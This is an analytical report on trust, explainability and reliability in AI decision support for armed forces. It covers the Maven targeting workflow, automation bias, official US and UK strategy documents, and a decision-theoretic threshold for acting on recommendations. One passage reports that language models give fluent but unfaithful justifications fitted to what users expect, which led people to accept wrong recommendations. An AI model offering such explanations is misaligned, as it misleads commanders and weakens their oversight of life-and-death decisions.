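# Trust, explainability and reliability in AI for military decision support

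## What military decision support does and what it means to trust it

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information, an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such software to find vehicles in satellite images, keep track of friendly and enemy units, schedule supplies and draft plans. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, these systems do not "make" decisions, but they often strongly influence the people who do.

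Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*, and the early versions ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Developers now use machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from patterns in large numbers of examples. These programs handle images, speech and text far better than the early versions did, but it is much harder to explain why they produce a given output.

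Unlike decision support software, autonomous weapons can select and attack a target with no further human input. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025) covers weapons with autonomous functions but not software that only advises. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out this gap in *AI Decision Support Systems* and criticize the reason for it, which is that officials presume advice leaves the human role intact. Whether it does depends on how people treat the advice. Trust matters because someone who approves every recommendation adds no safety, while someone who approves none gets no use out of the software.

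### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US military's main software for combining data and planning strikes would handle the sighting.

The video is one of many feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of Maven in 2024. A computer-vision model scans the frames and puts a yellow box around the shape it classifies as a vehicle. The software then plots the detection on a map with its other data about the place, including radar returns, intercepted signals, intelligence documents, and the positions of friendly units and civilians. Before Maven, analysts combined this information by hand, sometimes from printouts from terminals in different places.

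An analyst looks at the box and confirms or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit the vehicle, and a user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Militaries also use AI to match weapons to targets and to estimate collateral damage, according to HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague.

After the software draws a box around a possible target, and before anyone orders a strike, people have to filter out whatever it would be unlawful to hit. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven. In its account, this filtering comes before the staff set priorities and assign targets to firing units. The request to strike then goes up the chain of command. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets (Defense One,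 2026). Once the commander approves, the software can send the order to an artillery unit in the right format, and analysts watch the result through the same feeds.

A commander who approves a strike is therefore trusting both the image classifier and every database behind the recommendation, including those no AI ever touched. Errors in any of them carry over into the recommendation. Defense One reported on an accidental US strike on a girls' school in Iran. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had been part of the military base next door until a fence went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Even a perfect detector would have found a building there without showing that it no longer belonged to the base.

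### How different systems go wrong

Wood and colleagues rightly object that the term "military AI" lumps together programs that fail in quite different ways. The differences matter for trust because a check that catches one kind of error is useless against another.

Image-recognition models classify objects in sensor data. They can miss a tank or mistake a tractor for one, and both errors are more common when conditions differ from those in the training images. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. Developers who train it on Houston cannot assume that it will work on Russian or German towns. Probasco also reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Users may not always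 notice such a decline. Many models attach a confidence score to each detection, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that classifiers can give wrong answers high scores.

Data fusion can produce errors even when every detection is correct. If two sensors detect the same truck, the map may show two trucks. If one sensor sends many reports from a single valley, both the software and the staff may give that valley too much weight. Some fusion systems score people, and a score can be wrong about someone even when all the data behind it is accurate. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender system combined phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person.

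Planning aids assign aircraft and weapons to targets, and they forecast how the enemy will respond, which is much harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the assignment problem to parcel delivery, which companies handle every day with algorithms whose output a person can check. Experimental planners such as COA-GPT, which Gallitelli (2025) examines in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, can generate several courses of action for a staff to choose from, but an opponent's next move can't be calculated from physics the way a ballistic missile's landing point can. Probasco and colleagues add that few of the older combat models that went beyond physics were ever adequately validated. An officer who picks a plan because of its forecast may never find out whether the forecast was any good, because the same battle can't be fought again.

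Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports, answer questions and draft documents. They state falsehoods fluently, and the reader of a summary cannot see what it left out. Because of such omissions, Probasco and colleagues accept a summarising tool for a trained intelligence officer, but think it irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior commander who lacks the background to notice that an indicator is missing.

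Maven contains all of these. Asking whether an officer trusts Maven is a little like asking whether someone trusts a hospital.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and the individual has something to lose. Trusting a decision-support system therefore means expecting it to perform as needed when something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system recommends.

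People who trust a system tend to rely on it, but trust and reliance don't always go together. Lee and See point out that operators, the people who work directly with a system, may trust it and still leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators may also act on output they think is poor because of orders or a heavy workload.

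The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on the two traditions, combines the definitions. In its account, a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. An analyst whose opinion of a vehicle detector stays the same might therefore use it to count trucks but refuse to base a strike on it. Asking officers whether they "trust AI" is ambiguous unless the question specifies whether it means the attitude or the intention.

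An experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka shows how far people's attitude to an automated aid can differ from their behaviour. *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes how 80 students performed simulated flying tasks. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events in a hundred, and on six occasions it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right. They later estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, below the true figure of 94, yet on average they followed the wrong instruction in 3.9 cases out of 6. These were undergraduates with nothing at stake, so the rates may not carry over to soldiers. But a questionnaire alone would have suggested that the students trusted the aid too little, when in practice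 they relied on it too much.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe poor resolution, where large changes in what a system can do produce only small changes in how much people trust it. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 65 per cent in snow. If the two conditions are equally common, an operator who always expects 80 per cent is right on average but trusts the detector too little in clear weather and too much in snow.

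More trust is therefore an improvement only for people who trust a system too little. Someone whose trust is well calibrated will be suspicious of a bad system.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the system without checking it against other information, or despite that information. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. The students in her experiment made many errors of both kinds. Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students who worked without an aid.

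But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Automation bias is a harm to weigh against the tool's benefit, and finding it does not show that people would do better without the tool.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never looks at the evidence that would have exposed the error, from a strong form, in which the operator looks at it and defers to the machine anyway. The paper counts either as automation bias only if such evidence was available. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. The paper also excludes cases where the operator's workload was unreasonable.

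The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice because a machine gave it, even when the advice is good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that many avoid the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human.

Operators can make mistakes without being biased for or against a system's recommendations. Suppose an analyst accepts the detections marked by yellow boxes on clear days, but checks a second feed when there is smoke and rejects any detections it contradicts. The analyst will sometimes accept a false detection because both feeds were misleading, and will sometimes reject a true one. Both mistakes come from bad evidence rather than bias. So a count of how often operators accept or reject recommendations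 proves very little unless we also know how accurate the recommendations were and what else the operators could see.

### Explainability, transparency and reliability

Defence documents often fail to distinguish between reliability, transparency and explainability. Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions. Transparency means showing the user what the system is doing, what data it used and how certain it is. Explainability is the degree to which a system can give reasons its user can understand for a particular output.

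A staff officer might ask a language model why it ranked a bridge above a fuel depot on a target list, and receive a clear paragraph about supply routes and repair times. By the definition above, the system has explainability, since the officer understands the reasons. It lacks transparency if the officer cannot see which reports went into the ranking or how certain it is. It may also be unreliable, because a clear explanation can accompany a wrong ranking. The stated reasons may even have nothing to do with how the model produced the ranking. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models fabricate justifications that fit what the user expects, and they cite research in which such unfaithful explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

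By contrast, an image detector can have a strong test record in the relevant terrain but give no reasons for its outputs. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* describes many deep-learning systems as "black boxes" that give little or no insight into how they reach a result. It is far from obvious that a commander should prefer a system that gives reasons but lacks a strong test record.

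### Who has to trust

The operator needs to know when to recheck a box on the screen. The commander, who orders or approves the action and is responsible for it, usually cannot check the box personally and has to trust the operator and the software together.

The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions against civilian harm and to assess the information from all available sources. In the ICRC's account of the debate, software that analyses more information faster may help them meet these requirements, but overreliance on opaque and biased output may lead them to break the law.

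Allies often see only some of the data. Probasco reports that Maven can restrict data by a user's role or clearance, which helped NATO members join one of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises in 2023. An ally with restricted access may have to act on a conclusion whose sources it cannot inspect.

Legislatures have to fund these systems, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, according to CSIS. Members of the public have less direct power, though some of them write the software. Google, an early partner in the programme that produced Maven, left in 2018 after its employees protested. They objected to the company taking any part in military AI, so good test results would not have answered their objection.

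### The claim

Many defence planners hold that a lack of trust keeps these systems from wider use. The strongest version of this claim is that trust is the binding constraint on adoption, meaning that resolving the lack of trust would increase use, while removing the other limits would not.

Poor access to data, as well as lack of trust in the software, can seriously limit AI decision support. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how AI might speed up ammunition resupply and the planning of air strikes, and concluded that the main obstacle in both cases was access to the military's own data. In one of their examples, software has to assign four missiles to a target. It finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but cannot tell whether the pilots are qualified to fire that missile because the squadron keeps the qualifications in its own files. A planner's trust in the software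 would not give it access to those files. Access also depends on trust between colleagues, which a better algorithm will not improve. The owners of such data are often reluctant to share it for fear that others will misread it or find mistakes in it.

Officers may also hold back because nobody has shown them that a system is reliable in the conditions they expect to fight in. In that case their low trust may be well calibrated. They need evidence that the system works, or a system that deserves their trust, and a campaign to raise trust without either would do harm.

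The claim holds only if some systems work well enough to deserve more use than they get, and the data, money and authority to use them are already in place. Some of the people whose consent matters must also be holding back because they doubt the system. Removing that doubt must change what they do, when better data or faster procurement alone would not.

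## Official documents: why planners call trust the main barrier

The idea that trust limits how armed forces use intelligent machines predates the systems they now have. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, called for training techniques that "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) described trust as "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy". US and British planners have repeated the claim since, but they disagree about what the trust is for and what would produce it.

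### What the planners wrote

The Board was writing about machines with some freedom to act, from drones to advisory software. It expected commanders to use them first for understanding the situation and planning missions, both forms of decision support. It thought such a system must work, and that people must be able to tell when it has left its "envelope of competence", the range of conditions it can handle. Among other things, the Board suggested giving people a machine's training history, much as a new colleague can learn what to expect from a soldier's rank and service record.

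The Board predicted that the Pentagon would adopt untrusted systems only in "extreme cases", such as when there was no other way to carry out the mission. It also warned that people can trust a system too much, so it wanted calibrated trust.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, concentrated on explanations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, it predicted that the effectiveness of new AI systems "will be limited by the machine's inability to explain its decisions". It gave the example of an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software has recommended some activity for further investigation. Early AI programs could print out the steps they had followed, but machine learning systems produce no such record. DARPA saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods were often the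 hardest to explain.

DARPA invited several kinds of solution. Researchers could train a neural network so that its internal features correspond to things a person can name. They could use another type of model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Or they could leave the original model unchanged, observe how its outputs vary with its inputs, and fit a simpler model that approximates it. The user would then get an explanation of the simpler model, which may be clear but misdescribe the original. DARPA seems to have been aware of this risk, since it put "rationalize" in quotation marks when describing one version of this approach.

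*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the March 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, uses the term "justified confidence" instead of "trust". The term comes from an international engineering standard, under which people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The Commission argued that if AI systems routinely fail or behave unpredictably, leaders and operators will reject them, Congress will not fund them and the public will not support them.

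The Commission's claim is quite different from DARPA's. In its account, operators distrust and avoid AI systems because the systems fail, and the operators are right to do so, so the remedy is better engineering and testing. The Commission called for "an entirely new type" of testing because agencies had no common measures of whether an AI system would perform as intended.

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper on future command for the London think tank RUSI, starts from the premise that trust is essential at every level, from operators to the public. It draws on earlier literature and interviews, and builds on a report by QinetiQ, a company that sells technology to armed forces. It divides trust into five parts: trust in the decision to use AI for a given purpose, in the data, in how the system processes the data, in its outputs, and in the organisation around it. The parts multiply,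 so if any one is zero, overall trust is zero.

This is useful as a checklist, but almost impossible to refute as a theory of what holds AI back. Balis and O'Neill discuss the British military's trouble with classifying, storing and sharing its information under trust in data, and the structure of headquarters under trust in the organisation. If a squadron keeps its pilots' qualifications in files that nobody else can open, and that counts as a lack of trust, then any barrier would count as one. The claim that trust is the main barrier can be tested only if "trust" means what people expect of the system.

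British official statements put more weight on the public. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) promises an approach that will "enable – rather than constrain" the delivery of new tools. Its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), published the same month, aims to adopt AI "at pace and scale" while "demonstrating trustworthiness". The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) argues that dealing with the problems of AI early can strengthen public trust and protect operational effectiveness. An article in Defence and Security about Britain's Defence AI Centre quotes the fear that losing the trust of users and the public "would actually make us less ambitious". Trust in this sense is partly permission to proceed, and citizens could withdraw it even if every operator was happy with the system.

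Trust may also differ between countries. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, cite a survey of 18,000 adults worldwide in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. They worry that a rival with more trusting soldiers might adopt AI faster, and that reluctant commanders from one NATO country might delay an allied operation. But the survey covered the general public, so it does not show whether officers differ in the same way.

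### What the Pentagon paid for

Research budgets are one way to check what planners say about trust. Konaev and colleagues searched the 2020 research budgets of the US Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA for the word "trust" in descriptions of autonomy and AI research. They found it in 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 per cent) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (about 4 per cent).

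These figures come from a word search, which is a crude way to measure how much research addresses trust. Konaev and colleagues point out that other descriptions mentioned reliability, robustness, explainability and similar properties, all of which bear on trust. They also counted components, not dollars, so a large programme weighs as much as a small one. The safest reading is that the Pentagon paid mainly for better machines and hardly at all for research on how people come to trust them.

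Konaev and colleagues think this leaves a gap. They accept that engineering is necessary but argue that people respond differently to the same machine, and that trust built up within a team may not carry over when a new member joins. That is a fair point about calibration, but if the main problem was that systems did not work well enough, the Pentagon was right to spend its money on engineering. Konaev and colleagues themselves judged in 2021 that machine-learning systems were largely unready for operations, partly because they performed badly in new situations. Operators who distrusted such systems at the time were right. AI has improved enormously since then, so that judgement is a poor guide to whether distrust is still justified.

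### The argument in steps

The planners seldom spell out why trust should matter so much. Their reasoning can be reconstructed like this:

1. A tool has value only if people use it.
2. Operators and commanders decide whether to use it.
3. People who answer for lives will not act on what they cannot judge.

It follows that a tool its users cannot judge has no value, however accurate it is.

An unused tool is worthless, but a tool can go unused for many reasons, and most of them come up before any officer has an opinion about it. Somebody has to buy the software, clear it to run on a military network, connect it to data and train people on it. Use does not guarantee value either, since a staff that relies heavily on a bad target classifier would be better off without it.

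Officers have less choice about using these systems than the argument assumes. Balis and O'Neill point to missile defence, where most systems can detect and destroy an incoming missile without human intervention because a person would be too slow. In a headquarters, AI may be built into software that everyone has to use. Konaev and colleagues note that an algorithm embedded in decision-support software can be invisible to its user, and officers can't decline an algorithm's ranking if they don't know an algorithm produced it. Superiors can also order their staff to use a tool. Even then, a planner ordered to open the program can ignore its recommendation or redo the work by hand.

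People sometimes act on what they cannot judge, so the claim that they will not is the weakest step in the argument. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an automated aid even though the instruments in front of them would have exposed the error. Balis and O'Neill observe that most people rely on mobile phones without knowing how they work, because the phones have worked so far.

"Judge" is also ambiguous. An officer might judge a single recommendation by following the reasons for it, or judge the whole system by its record. The planners who ask for explanations have the first in mind, but the second can be enough. Balis and O'Neill describe how French parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment after the army introduced machines to pack parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed,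 which helped restore confidence. The jump gave the regiments a little evidence that the machine worked and showed them that the person responsible shared their risk, but it didn't explain how the machine folded a parachute. The story comes from an interview with one retired colonel, and the machine involved no AI.

Understanding a machine may not be enough, either. According to Balis and O'Neill, NASA used its early Mars rovers' autonomy less than it could have because it feared the consequences of a failure. Instead, large teams of engineers managed the rovers in detail, and they presumably understood the rovers about as well as anyone could. A better explanation would not have made a failure any less serious.

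The Board's exception for "extreme cases" implies that people will use a system they distrust when they have no other way to do the job. If so, how much trust they require depends on the alternative. A planning staff with two days to assign aircraft to targets may well prefer its own methods to a program it barely knows. With only ten minutes, the same staff may accept the program's plan without trusting the program any more than before.

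Even if all three steps were sound, they would show only that trust is necessary. Officers could already trust these tools enough and be held back by something else. Whether trust is the main barrier depends on what stops officers from using the tools. A strategy paper is good evidence of what planners believe and want to fund, but poor evidence of why an officer stopped using a program and went back to the whiteboard.

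Balis and O'Neill report that the decision-support tools then in use in British defence attracted high confidence, yet they also describe experiments with AI in command as limited in scale and scope. This counts against the strong claim that distrust is the only barrier. If it were, the trusted tools should have spread. But the tools were simple, and their few users had either helped to develop them or knew the developers. Officers who had never met the developers might not share that confidence, so distrust could still become the obstacle if the tools were used more widely.

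### Who defines "trustworthy"

Planners who agree that AI has to be trustworthy may still want incompatible things. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025), a former US Army officer and defence official describes how engineers, operators and lawyers would each define "trustworthy".

Engineers would define trust by technical assurance and spend money on laboratory tests, secure development and resistance to tampering, such as an enemy's attempt to corrupt the training data. Plummer objects that the resulting systems would probably be elegant and secure but brittle. If full assurance proved impossible, the Pentagon could spend heavily on systems it never fielded.

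Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would look for explainability, human involvement in decisions and compatibility with allies' systems. Plummer agrees that these goals are important, but he thinks the spending would go towards ensuring that someone can be blamed when things go wrong, and that adoption would stay low while officials refined their legal frameworks.

Operators would want equipment that is reliable, easy to use and tough enough for the battlefield, and they would judge its trustworthiness by whether people adopt it. Plummer considers this the hardest standard to meet under current procurement rules, and arguably the only one that matters in combat. He proposes that Congress require an assessment of operator trust before an AI system goes into production, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer have the power to settle conflicts between the definitions.

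Plummer is persuasive about procurement. One of his examples, radios that pass every laboratory test but overheat in the field, shows what can happen when users are left out. But his standard is seriously flawed because operators can be wrong. A unit that trusts a system too much would give it an excellent assessment. He proposes measuring operator trust by asking whether the system performs when communications are poor, whether it reduces mental load, whether staff can connect it to their other software without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully. These are good questions, but none directly measures how often the system's recommendations are correct. Operators in the field often can't easily tell, since someone who approves a strike on a building may never learn what was inside.

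The engineers' tests are therefore still needed, and Plummer keeps them as "enabling" definitions. His argument also implies that bad procurement often causes distrust. If warfighters distrust AI because the Pentagon buys tools that don't suit them, buying better ones will build trust, and procurement is the constraint to work on.

### The rival barriers

Most of the bodies that called trust essential named other obstacles too. The Defense Science Board's recommendations for speeding up adoption cover software engineering, cyber security, testing, doctrine and workforce training. It noted that the Pentagon had historically struggled to specify, develop and test systems that consist mostly of software. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which said operators would refuse to use unreliable AI, also wrote that "antiquated technology, cumbersome processes" and badly designed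 incentives were holding back people who already wanted to use AI, as quoted in TWZ's *National Security Commission Warns U.S. Is Not Prepared to Defend or Compete*. The commission's *AI and Warfare* adds digital skills, infrastructure and suitable concepts of operation to the list.

Britain has a similar problem. At a UK parliamentary hearing, a committee chair listed some of the many bodies trying to coordinate AI adoption across the Ministry of Defence. The chair told the minister that witnesses had described a "say-do gap", in which the ministry's rhetoric exceeded what it delivered, and also remarked on the lack of obvious measures of delivery. Without such measures, the ministry would have trouble telling whether distrust was slowing adoption.

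The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) departs most sharply from the view that trust is the main barrier. The secretary issued it on 9 January 2026 as a signed memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, and the word "trust" does not appear in its six pages. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and the obstacles he lists are bureaucratic. He orders officials to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network), test and evaluation, contracting and hiring.

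The memorandum sets deadlines to support this. Every part of the department had 30 days to hand over an up-to-date catalogue of its data. Any office that refuses a data request from the chief AI office must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Seven leading projects, one of which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, must show their progress every month. If the planners who blame distrust are right, officers will not use the tools that result.

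The two diagnoses conflict over testing. The Commission saw testing as the source of justified confidence, while the secretary lists it with contracting and hiring. His sentence is loosely built, and he may have meant removing whatever slows testing down rather than removing tests. But the same sentence goes on to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he thinks at least some testing rules inhibit them too. Elsewhere he writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means the match between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it intend. He does not define the term in the memorandum or say how imperfect is acceptable, which is most of what a commander needs to know when deciding whether to rely on a recommendation.

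The strategy also means that the models officers are asked to trust may change often. It requires arrangements with AI companies that let the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The rule makes sense because newer models are usually more capable and may lack the faults of older ones, but frequent replacement gives officers less time to learn how far to trust each model. Suppose a new model arrives every two months and an analyst checks 40 of its recommendations in that time. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would make about two errors, but one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would also make two or fewer in more than a fifth of such periods. The analyst could not reliably tell the two models apart before the next replacement came, and would have to depend on somebody else's tests.

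AI developers often attach usage policies to their models. The secretary also wants models free from any policy that might limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. When Google's employees objected to military work in 2018, the company could leave the programme. Under the new clause, a company can still refuse a contract, but it cannot accept it and rule out particular lawful uses.

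The armed services have since taken up the same themes. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued under the January strategy, tells every leader to "dismantle barriers". In July the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a plan for a "data-ready" force that makes decisions faster. Members of Congress showed more interest in oversight. Both armed services committees wrote versions of the 2026 defence bill that called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University.

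The January memorandum is no better evidence of what stops officers from using AI than the documents that blame distrust, because it too states a belief. But it could lead to evidence, because it orders the department to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base most decisions about future funding on the results. If use rose sharply once the data and approvals were in place, while officers' opinions of the systems stayed the same, distrust would look like a minor obstacle.

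Usage figures could also mislead. A programme manager whose budget depends on use has a reason to push people to log in, and under the memorandum, exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI risk a funding review. An officer who opens the software to protect the unit's funding and then plans by hand would count as a user, and so would one who accepts every recommendation without checking it. To distinguish these officers from one with calibrated trust, the department would need to record which recommendations each officer accepted and how many of those were right.

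## Theory: when it is right to rely on a recommendation

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but nobody can do that without already knowing the answer. An officer who acts on recommendations that each have a 95 per cent chance of being correct will still be wrong about one time in twenty, and may have decided well every time. Even a complete record of which recommendations the officer accepted, and which were right, would therefore not settle whether the officer relied on the system too much or too little.

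*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fairer standard, which compares people's decisions with those of a perfectly rational person who has the same information.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is correct, given everything the officer knows. Let c_w be the cost of acting on a wrong recommendation, and c_m the cost of ignoring a right one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, and ignoring has an expected cost of p × c_m. Acting is therefore the better choice when

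p > c_w / (c_w + c_m)

Doctors use the same rule. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) applies it to a patient who may be ill, where the two possible losses come from treating a healthy person and from leaving a sick one untreated.

If a commander considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is a 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent, chance that the recommendation is correct. If a wasted drone flight is a quarter as bad as a missed target, the threshold for sending a drone to take a closer look is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. A recommendation with a 60 per cent chance of being correct is therefore enough to justify sending the drone, but falls well short of justifying the strike.

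Users of the formula have to decide for themselves how bad each kind of error is. Nobody can measure how many missed targets equal one wrongly bombed house, and the law of war requires precautions whatever the answer. But the formula helps separate two disagreements that are easy to confuse. Better tests can settle a disagreement between two officers about p, but not one about how bad each kind of error is.

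### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A detector might catch 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly flag 5 per cent of other objects. How far to trust its flags then depends on the base rate, the proportion of targets among all the objects it examines.

| Per 10,000 objects | 2% are targets | 30% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 180 | 2,700 |
| Other objects flagged | 490 | 350 |
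| Chance that a flag is right | 27% | 89% |
| Targets missed | 20 | 300 |
| Chance that an unflagged object is a target | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Objects classified correctly | 94.9% | 93.5% |

Where targets are rare, most flags are wrong because there are so many other objects to misidentify. Neither flag reaches the 90 per cent threshold for a strike, but both justify sending the drone.

The detector classifies slightly more objects correctly in the area where nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong, so telling an operator that it is "94 per cent accurate" is almost no help. The operator also needs to know the base rate, which in war nobody knows exactly and which changes whenever the enemy moves. A confidence score tuned on images where 30 per cent of objects were targets will likewise be far too high where only 2 per cent are.

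Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that only a small proportion of a detector's warnings may be true, even if the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most alarms will be false. Making a detector stricter means that more of its warnings are true, but it also misses more targets. Suppose the detector above caught only 70 per cent of targets but wrongly flagged just 0.5 per cent of other objects. Where 2 per cent of objects are targets, its flags would be right 74 per cent of the time instead of 27, but it would miss 60 targets instead of 20.

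A commander can also look again before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) says doctors should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat when it is above an upper one, and run a test in between. Suppose a second sensor is as good as the first, makes independent mistakes and has no drawbacks. With Kohn's formulas and the losses from the strike example, the thresholds are about 33 and 99 per cent.

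The 89 per cent flag lies between them, so it is worth checking with a second sensor. If that sensor agrees, the chance that the object is a target rises to 99 per cent. The 27 per cent flag lies below both. Even if the second sensor agreed, the chance would be only 87 per cent, which is still too low for a strike, so the commander would need a third source or a better sensor. These combined figures assume that the sensors' mistakes are independent. If a decoy can fool both cameras, their agreement adds very little evidence that the object is a target.

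### Use, misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for errors in using automation, and *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) adopted them for the US Army Research Laboratory. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, and "disuse" is neglecting or underusing it. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a task without regard for how people will then perform. Under the decision rule, misuse is acting on a recommendation whose p is below the threshold, and disuse is ignoring one whose p is above it.

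Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that the false alarms often arise because designers ignored the base rate when trading them off against missed detections. Much of the blame therefore falls on the designer. Some apparent disuse also isn't a mistake. An operator who refuses to strike on a flag that is right 27 per cent of the time is following the rule. But if the same operator loses patience and stops sending drones to look at flagged objects, that is disuse, because 27 per cent is above the threshold for a flight.

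### How trust grows and falls

The psychologist Bonnie Muir argued that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. They first notice that the machine is predictable, then judge it dependable, and finally have faith that it will cope with situations they haven't seen.

Muir and Moray tested this order in 1996 on operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant and found roughly the reverse, with faith coming first. This is plausible, since a new user has often read what a machine is for but has never seen it work. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Given these conflicting results, the order of the stages is a poor basis for a training programme.

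Muir and Moray also found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even when it did not harm the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components.

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changes over time. As Lee and See summarise the work, a fault reduces trust most when it happens, and the effect then fades gradually. A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large constant one, because operators can learn to correct for the constant error.

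Lee and Moray found that self-confidence also matters. Operators tended to take manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and low trust in the machine. Two officers who trust a planning aid equally may therefore use it differently because one is more confident in their own planning, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. An operator who switches a system off stops seeing what it can do, so their trust cannot recover. An operator who trusts the system watches it less closely, may miss its occasional faults, and so trusts it even more. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust can lead one operator to automate everything and another to do everything by hand. If so, a unit's first weeks with a new tool could affect how much it relies on the tool more than the following year does.

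Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, applies this research to armed forces. He notes that people often start out expecting a machine to work perfectly, and that once it makes errors they tend to go straight from too much trust to too little. But Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found signs that reliance falls less than stated trust after errors. None of the six formally measured calibration. A researcher could measure it by taking all the cases in which operators put the chance of a correct recommendation at 80 per cent, and checking whether about 80 per cent of those recommendations were correct.

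### Keeping a running estimate

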